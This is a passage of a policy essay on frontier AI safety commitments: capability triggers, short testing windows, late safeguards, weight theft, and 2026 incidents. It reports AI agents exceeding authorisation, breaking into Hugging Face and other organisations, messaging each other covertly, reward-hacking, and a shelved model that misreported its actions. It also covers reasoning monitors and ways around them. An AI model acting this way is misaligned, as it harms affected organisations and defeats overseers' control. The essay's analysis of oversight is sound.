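The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI invented to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's version scores its own models and includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores, with a bend at a chosen model. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier pace. With the bend at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier pace. At 4.28 times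 the earlier pace, two months bring as much progress as 8.6 months did before.

The factor more than doubled when the bend was moved by one model. Hardly any models come after the bend, so the steeper line's slope mostly reflects Mythos Preview itself. The scores alone suggest a smaller leap. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, an eight-point gain that would have taken about six months at the old pace. Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would continue. Nine days after Mythos Preview, it announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line.

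Epoch AI's own index, which follows the best model from any company, has risen much more steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026 works out to about 16 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress on three other measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

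An industry-wide index can rise steadily while one company makes a large step, because a company that has fallen behind can improve quickly without moving the top score much. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. But the public models may not be the best evidence. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit the view that there was a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue for that view.

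METR had access to those scores for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, it is close to the lower of Anthropic's two factors, and a rough doubling of the pace is more plausible than a single eight-month leap.

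For a trigger, however, the size of the step between two tested models matters more than the average pace. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. If the rule also holds roughly for Anthropic's index, a step of eight points is 1.6 doublings, or about a threefold increase in the horizon. With monthly testing, a six-month response and a four-month doubling time, the buffer must be 3.4-fold, and an eight-point step would use up nearly all of it.

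A model can also stay close to trend on a general index while one of its abilities improves much faster than expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). Using data up to April 2026, the researchers' median forecast was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, though it scored near the maximum on their tests and their full range was eight minutes to an hour. Astra was close to the usual trend on Epoch AI's index, but on this ability it was probably years ahead of the forecast. The ability is relevant to safety testing because METR's check on GPT-5 relied on reading the model's reasoning.

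Large jumps in capability are unusual. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning training could bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's estimate at the time. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. A buffer wide enough for a year like 2025 would work most of the time, but it would be least likely to work for the exceptional model that makes a buffer necessary.

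### Days instead of months

Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this "reckless", and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

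Outside evaluators still had little time to test models in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects this to get worse.

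Four business days is too short for most of what an outside tester would want to do. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review any run that looks like cheating. METR also spends time beforehand on elicitation, trying setups on a small group of tasks. A tester who rushes the elicitation is likely to underestimate the model, and one who rushes the review may end up with an estimated range as wide as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

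SecureBio's reports also contain gaps. For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with expertise in virology and molecular biology questioned the model and found that it gave experts meaningful help with research that could also be used to cause harm. In another assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio said it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated person.

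The most direct test of the biology threshold takes far longer than any of these windows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices that ran from June to August 2025. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the control group had only the internet.

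About 5.2 percent of the AI group (four people) completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of the control group (five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with no help and with a good deal of help. A larger trial would narrow it but would probably take more time.

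The results came out in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. Participants had used models that were already on sale, so the results could not have prompted safeguards before release. They also came too late to settle the question for newer models. METR estimates that the time horizon of the leading models grew about sixfold between o3, released in April 2025, and Opus 4.6, released the same month as the results, though time horizon may be a poor guide to usefulness in a laboratory. A developer that waited for a similar trial of each new model would have fallen far behind its rivals.

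Competition shortens the testing window mainly because a company that tests for longer sells an older model. Suppose two companies improve their models equally fast, but one tests each finished model for six months and the other releases at once. The first company's model will always be six months behind. If capability doubles every seven months, that is a factor of 1.8, and if it doubles every four months, a factor of 2.8. So the six months that OpenAI gave GPT-4 would lose it more customers today than in 2023, even if everyone at the company cared about safety just as much.

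Frequent releases put pressure on outside evaluators as well. METR warns that its list of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models. In an August copy of the page, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no measurement. Evaluators have little power to ask for more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", because they decide who gets access. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

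Outsiders can also evaluate models without working to a release date. METR's study of Anthropic lasted about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and covered unreleased models. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who are present throughout development don't need a set testing period before release, but they still need to be independent, and Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

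### Can automated and earlier tests make up for it?

In reply to the Financial Times report, OpenAI said it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. The companies say they no longer depend on one long test at the end. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, combines automated tests that can run often with deeper expert assessments, and Business Standard describes companies testing internally throughout development to find problems during training. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, since some harms can occur without a release.

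Developers can test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. These tests can reveal a dangerous capability weeks or months before the model is finished, which even six months of thorough testing after training can't do. Frequent checkpoint tests also split a large gain in capability between two released models into several smaller ones, which is the best available defence against a jump like Mythos Preview's. If the tests run automatically, the extra rounds take little time.

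Results from an earlier checkpoint may still understate what the finished model can do. Developers often add a good deal of ability in the last stages of training, and the tools that people will use with the model may not exist yet when the checkpoint comes out. A developer can allow for this with a wider buffer, and could estimate how much wider to make it by comparing earlier models' checkpoint scores with what the released versions could do a few months later.

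Automated tests work less well for the capabilities that matter most. They work best where a computer can check the answer, and the leading models already get nearly perfect scores on those questions. For questions without a checkable answer, companies increasingly use another AI model as the judge. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that such judges can overlook harmful information or mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning. They may therefore also miss evidence of a dangerous capability.

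The reply is therefore fairly convincing for hacking and programming, provided that developers keep writing harder tasks, but much weaker for help to novices with biological weapons. A company can't run a three-month laboratory trial on every checkpoint. It could run one occasionally, compare the results with the same models' scores on quick tests, and then use later models' scores to estimate how much they would help a novice. One trial of models from mid-2025, with an uncertain result, is very little to base such estimates on.

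## Are the safeguards ready when a threshold is crossed?

A test result helps only if the developer can put safeguards in place before someone misuses the model. Anthropic has had to do this for biological weapons and OpenAI for hacking, and each was late in protecting at least one way of accessing its models. No developer has yet managed to put safeguards in place against a foreign state stealing model weights.

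| Danger | Trigger fired | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons, through Anthropic's public products | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Help with weapons, through contractors' access to Anthropic's models | 22 May 2025 | April 2026 |
| Hacking, through OpenAI's public products | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026, by OpenAI's account |
| Hacking, during OpenAI's own training and testing | 7 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 for the largest run on hold |
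| Theft of weights by a capable state | Anthropic has not declared one | None by August 2026 |

### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 has to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed the higher level. It announced the new protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

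The safeguards for the public products were ready when the model was released, as the policy's defenders had hoped, because Anthropic had started on them before any model required them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but the company expected that a model in the near future might. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate models that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also limited outbound traffic from its systems to stop a thief from copying all the weights.

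Anthropic had also narrowed the requirement on 14 May, eight days before the launch, so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The old text had explicitly exempted only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (one that works for almost any request) is more likely to cause than theft. The changelog adds that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is plausible, although a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Because the change came so close to the launch, outsiders can't easily tell how much of Anthropic's readiness came from the narrower requirement.

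*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic falls short even of the narrower standard. Anthropic has promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams, which the post notes include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own cloud services, so an espionage team there would start much closer to the weights than an ordinary hacker. Only someone with access to Anthropic's security arrangements could confirm whether it meets the standard.

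### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable people its weapons thresholds are about.

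The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so conversations the classifiers would have caught never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

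Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, arguing in part that most conversations were short and that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the second point in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), suggesting that a group stuck on one or two specific problems could gain a great deal from a single conversation. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on how well Sonnet 5 searched, since people read only 92 transcripts.

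The safeguards were eleven months late on this route, whether or not anyone took advantage. Harm was possible from the day Opus 4 came out. The Next Web quotes no estimate of how likely it was, but reports Anthropic's view that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

The company's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, also missed the gap because it did not consider the contractors' platforms. Anthropic has since corrected that report's assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and it thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. It found another gap in April, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that gave them Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within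 90 minutes of learning about it.

An announcement of new safeguards therefore gives the date on which a company believes they work. An outside observer would measure a response time of zero by the announcement and eleven months by the slowest route.

### OpenAI's four weeks

OpenAI had more warning of dangerous hacking ability than Anthropic had of weapons ability. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it strengthened its defences against hackers with every later launch. Six months after that first release, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still unreleased, had reached the higher threshold, Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

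A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Confirming that Astra had reached Critical took another three and a half weeks. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September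 and began a limited release two days later.

OpenAI delayed Astra's release until it judged the safeguards sufficient, so they came in time for people outside the company. They were late for internal use, where the framework also requires them for a Critical model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, so such work had been going on. OpenAI says severe harm could come from malicious users or from a model that takes unauthorised actions, and that the second risk exists during development. Harm from unauthorised actions therefore became possible as soon as Astra had the capability, some time before the tests detected it.

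The response would probably have been slower if an accident had not already started it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August once new requirements were in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for this work, so the trigger was only partly responsible for it.

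OpenAI also believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they did not cover the environment where the test was running. Anthropic's safeguards had a similar gap, which its contractors had got through. Both companies had protected customer access before their own operations.

How well the safeguards worked on the day of release is hard to judge. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for classifiers and account monitoring to catch. A new round of red-teaming was still under way two days before the release. In a simulated copy of the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran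 these tests itself, and they cover misbehaviour it already knew about.

OpenAI saved time by accepting crude safeguards. A filter that blocks too much is quicker to build than one that blocks only what it should, and the company can refine it later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. The company also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, so the safeguards had less to protect.

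Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the release, but this followed half a year of work on defences at the High level and several weeks of emergency work on the training systems. If a company always needed only a month to respond and tested every month, the formula for the safety buffer would give a factor of only 1.4 at a four-month doubling time. A company starting from nothing should expect to take much longer to respond, and would therefore need a larger buffer.

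### How long would it take to stop a state from stealing the weights?

The usual measure of protection for model weights is a set of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in 2024. In Painter's summary, the lowest levels match ordinary commercial practice, the third can deter hackers who do not work for a government, and the higher ones are meant to deter states. The fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND judged it "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this judgment when it explained why it could not promise to meet its own higher requirements alone.

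Painter said in February 2025 that people disagreed about how well a company could keep a determined state out, or for how long. He added that some companies reach the front of the field with fewer than 30 employees, and that one person had told him meeting the security requirements might mean taking the entire team off research.

Progress since then has been slow. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company's protections are still designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover states using newly discovered chains of flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can stop such attacks. Its public list of ten main controls includes two-person approval for access to the weights and a cap on outgoing traffic, but the company has blacked out the caveats on six of the ten.

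The class of attacker that Anthropic could stop did not change between May 2025 and July 2026, when the period covered by the report ends. Over that time Anthropic announced at least four new models. With capabilities doubling every four months, they would have grown elevenfold. Research on stronger protection had begun only recently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. It is still looking for methods, and has yet to build, install and check them.

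Suppose that this work takes two years and that the company tests its models every six months. If time horizons double every four months, the safety buffer would have to be about 180-fold. If the danger began with tasks of 160 hours, as in the earlier example, the early-warning threshold would have to be 53 minutes, which OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April 2025. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the threshold would be about eight hours. The two years are a guess, and time horizon is only a rough stand-in for danger. But if the response takes this long, a sensible threshold is so far below the dangerous level that leading models have already crossed it, and a capability test can no longer help decide when to start the work.

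Pausing doesn't solve the problem either, because a company that stopped all training on the day of the test result would still have to protect its existing model from theft for two years or delete it.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights from theft to get harder. Its computing is spreading across more providers, some with weaker security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers with access to good models gain an advantage. As companies close off other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

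### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. When it withdrew that promise in February 2026, it gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also blamed slow government action and its own ambiguous test results. The company could have kept the promise by defining the next level's safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have gone against the policy's intended spirit.

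Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model good enough at AI research to fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

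These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Safeguards are most likely to be late in such a race, because everyone is in a hurry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

The argument from competition is stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a leading company can evidently manage a short pause. But Anthropic is probably right that if it paused for two years to build security that can withstand state attackers, it would lose its place among the leading companies. The old policy treated short and long pauses alike. A replacement could have kept an unconditional promise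 to pause for, say, two or three months.

Anthropic accepts in its August report that its work speeds up its competitors, as Mowshowitz recounts. Rivals train on Claude's answers, Anthropic's research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the whole industry. Because Anthropic has some of the strongest models, a pause would slow its competitors a little as well as itself. Anthropic still concludes that the benefits of continuing outweigh the downsides, but Mowshowitz thinks it can't judge this objectively.

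Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about what it can't do than to keep commitments it would break in practice. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. A year earlier, Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had done so. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for this situation. A developer that thought stopping would be worse than continuing could go on, but it would have to tell the authorities that the total risk was now intolerable and call for the state to intervene. Painter thought it useful for companies to say openly that they could not keep to their red lines alone, because governments and the public could then impose those lines on everyone.

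Harsher critics conclude that conditional promises have failed and that the effort should have gone into laws that slow AI development directly. Defenders answer that slowing down of any kind has had too little political support, and that this is a stronger objection to an immediate slowdown than to a conditional one.

The withdrawal followed several smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer between its tests and the danger level, because it thought the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had crowded out better ones. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared two months later, shortly before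 the release of Opus 4. Anthropic gave a defensible reason for each change, but dropping the buffer and testing less often both shorten the warning time, and neither makes the safeguards quicker to build.

By August 2026 Anthropic had also changed its threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" a capable group to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company says its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights to roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop states. Anthropic cannot do that yet. The recommendation was no longer binding on the company by then, so the rewording did not release it from a duty, but it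 did remove an occasion on which the company would have had to say publicly that its safeguards were late.

Mowshowitz now expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway when a model seems dangerous without formally crossing one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly decided well so far. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count, since otherwise a commitment adds nothing to the company's judgment at the time. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, because companies would not write strict rules if they could never relax them.

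### Were the precautionary declarations early?

Defenders can point out that both companies acted before they had proof. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having determined that Opus 4 needed it, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out a Critical capability. They can argue that this kind of precaution recovers some of the time lost through capability testing.

The defence is strong for Opus 4. The evidence stayed inconclusive for so long afterwards that the trigger probably fired before the capability had fully developed, or at worst around the same time. Anthropic also says that it could introduce ASL-3 on its own and at a reasonable cost. The contractors' gap was a failure to install the safeguard everywhere, and an earlier trigger would not have prevented it.

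Astra's case is weaker. The precautionary announcement came 25 days before the confirmation, but in those days OpenAI gathered more evidence about a model it already had, and it described no leap in ability between the two dates. The model most likely had the capability before the trigger fired.

The difference arises because "cannot rule out" depends on the company's doubt, whereas somebody chooses the width of a safety buffer in advance. Doubt begins when the tests stop being reassuring, which may happen far from the real danger or close to it, depending on luck. Doubt came early in biology because models found quick quizzes too easy long before anyone could show that a model helps novices in a laboratory. By the time hacking tests raised doubts about Astra, it could already find unknown flaws. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, they may have no doubts until it is too late.

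The 25 days that OpenAI gained were useful because a developer can set up filters and monitoring or delay a release within weeks. That much time would have made almost no difference to protection against theft by a state.

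## What can go wrong in training and internal use, before the release tests?

Delaying Astra's release kept it away from malicious customers, but OpenAI's own staff and systems were already working with the model. Developers always have a model before their customers do, often by months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes how, during that period, someone can steal the model, an insider can misuse it, or the model itself can do harm while the company trains, tests or uses it. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

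A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so METR thinks that merely storing a powerful model could be an unacceptable risk. Insiders often have access to a more dangerous version than customers do, because researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the finished product's refusals, to find out what a model can do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives the examples of an employee who uses such a version to run a large cyberattack and one who gets a model to hand its weights to a foreign government.

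A model can cause harm without any malicious person being involved. In much of today's training, a model practises by running programs and using files and software tools, so it can affect real systems long before the public has access to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. Sabotage would be harder to notice. Models now write much of their developers' code, and if a model hid an inconvenient result or misled researchers, it would be hard to catch because in research nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

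The hypothetical company from earlier finished training on 1 April, got its test result on 1 May and planned to release on 1 July. If staff start using the model on 1 April and the danger arises inside the company, the warning time is minus one month. An early-warning result on 1 February would give the company two months, but it needs five. Postponing the release doesn't help in either case. The company would have to keep its own staff and systems away from the model, a much greater sacrifice than a delayed release because it wants to use the model for its own research.

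### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their models had acted without permission during training or testing.

| What happened | When the model acted | When the developer noticed | How the developer responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Disclosed the cases on 30 July |
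| An unreleased OpenAI model published test results against instructions | By mid-May | By 20 July | Withdrew the model, then gave it back to staff with better safeguards |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | First unauthorised message on 12 May, break-in on 11 July | One team in late May, security staff on 19 July | Began stopping the tests on 19 July and later paused some training for two weeks |
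| OpenAI's agents probed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people | June | August | Case became public in September |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Stopped that training run, then paused much other work |

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release. A pre-release test would therefore not have caught the problem, however early OpenAI had scheduled it.

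During training in May, the model's agents (copies working on separate tasks) started leaving each other messages, which OpenAI had not allowed, and by 26 May one of them had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, security staff closed some of the gaps and testing resumed. On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 of its production servers and obtained some private data. In the following week they got into OpenAI's internal systems.

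OpenAI's security staff discovered the activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by an AI agent. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

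The break-in came more than six weeks after OpenAI's team first saw the signs and two weeks after the alert. OpenAI had already built monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. Measured by the five dates, the delay came at the decision. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. More warning would probably not have helped while the people who saw the signs were not talking to the people who could stop the test.

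An earlier capability trigger would not have helped much either. OpenAI released its first model rated High in hacking five months before the break-in, but its framework requires strong safeguards at that level only before deployment.

The independent evidence does not cover the most important weeks. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff saw in May and June, and why they carried on, comes from OpenAI.

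### When the test does the damage

The harm occurred during the test that OpenAI was running to find out how good its models were at hacking and decide which safeguards they would need. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards.

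Good elicitation requires something like this, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses half the tasks. Difficult tests raise the danger further. The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not find an answer kept trying and began to look for it where they were not supposed to look. Testers need harder tasks and stronger elicitation to find capabilities in time, but both also make an accident during the test more likely.

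This doesn't mean that developers should test less. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But testing them that way would probably understate what they could do if someone removed those protections. Monitoring is a better compromise because it need not change the model's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved those monitors by studying this incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

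OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This cuts the response time from weeks to half an hour for misbehaviour that the monitors catch. It doesn't help with misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning, and Astra can do some tasks without writing out any reasoning.

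Anthropic had left the same gap. Its models broke into three organisations during hacking tests, and the company says they were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the view of Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the model themselves. Staff may be working with a version quite different from the one that testers evaluate with all its safeguards on.

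Training can also make the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings for unauthorised ways to succeed, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, copied the original instead and received a high reward. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report dates the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion to more than two months before the incident. A test of the finished model would have come after the model had learned this behaviour.

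### Two pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI withdrew the research model, locked away its weights and, in August, began its first pause. On 20 September, just over three weeks after it restarted its largest planned run, an agent in training got out again. By 25 September OpenAI had disclosed this and paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

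OpenAI took about eight weeks to stop the tests after its team first saw the agents' behaviour in May, compared with at most five days in September. August's stricter rules evidently did not prevent another escape, but they or the experience of July may have helped the company notice it sooner.

OpenAI's September pause is a doubtful success for if-then commitments. The company stopped when its safeguards proved inadequate, but it did so in response to an actual escape, when any harm the escape could do was already possible. A pause before training begins would reduce the risk in advance. Anthropic has reportedly done this on a small scale. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security.

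### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in September after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI was also concerned about how the model communicated back to users. If an assistant with access to a company's files does more than its user asked and then describes its actions inaccurately, the user may not find out until after it has caused damage.

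Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of such choices, which currently depend on the company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, warned that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

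The case is good evidence that a developer can hold back a valuable product when its tests go badly. A dangerous capability evaluation might have missed the problem, because it measures what a model can do, whereas OpenAI was worried about what this model tended to do. The decision also protected only people outside the company. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. OpenAI's September pause, which covered use with tools, partly met this objection, but only while it lasted.

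### What METR found inside four companies

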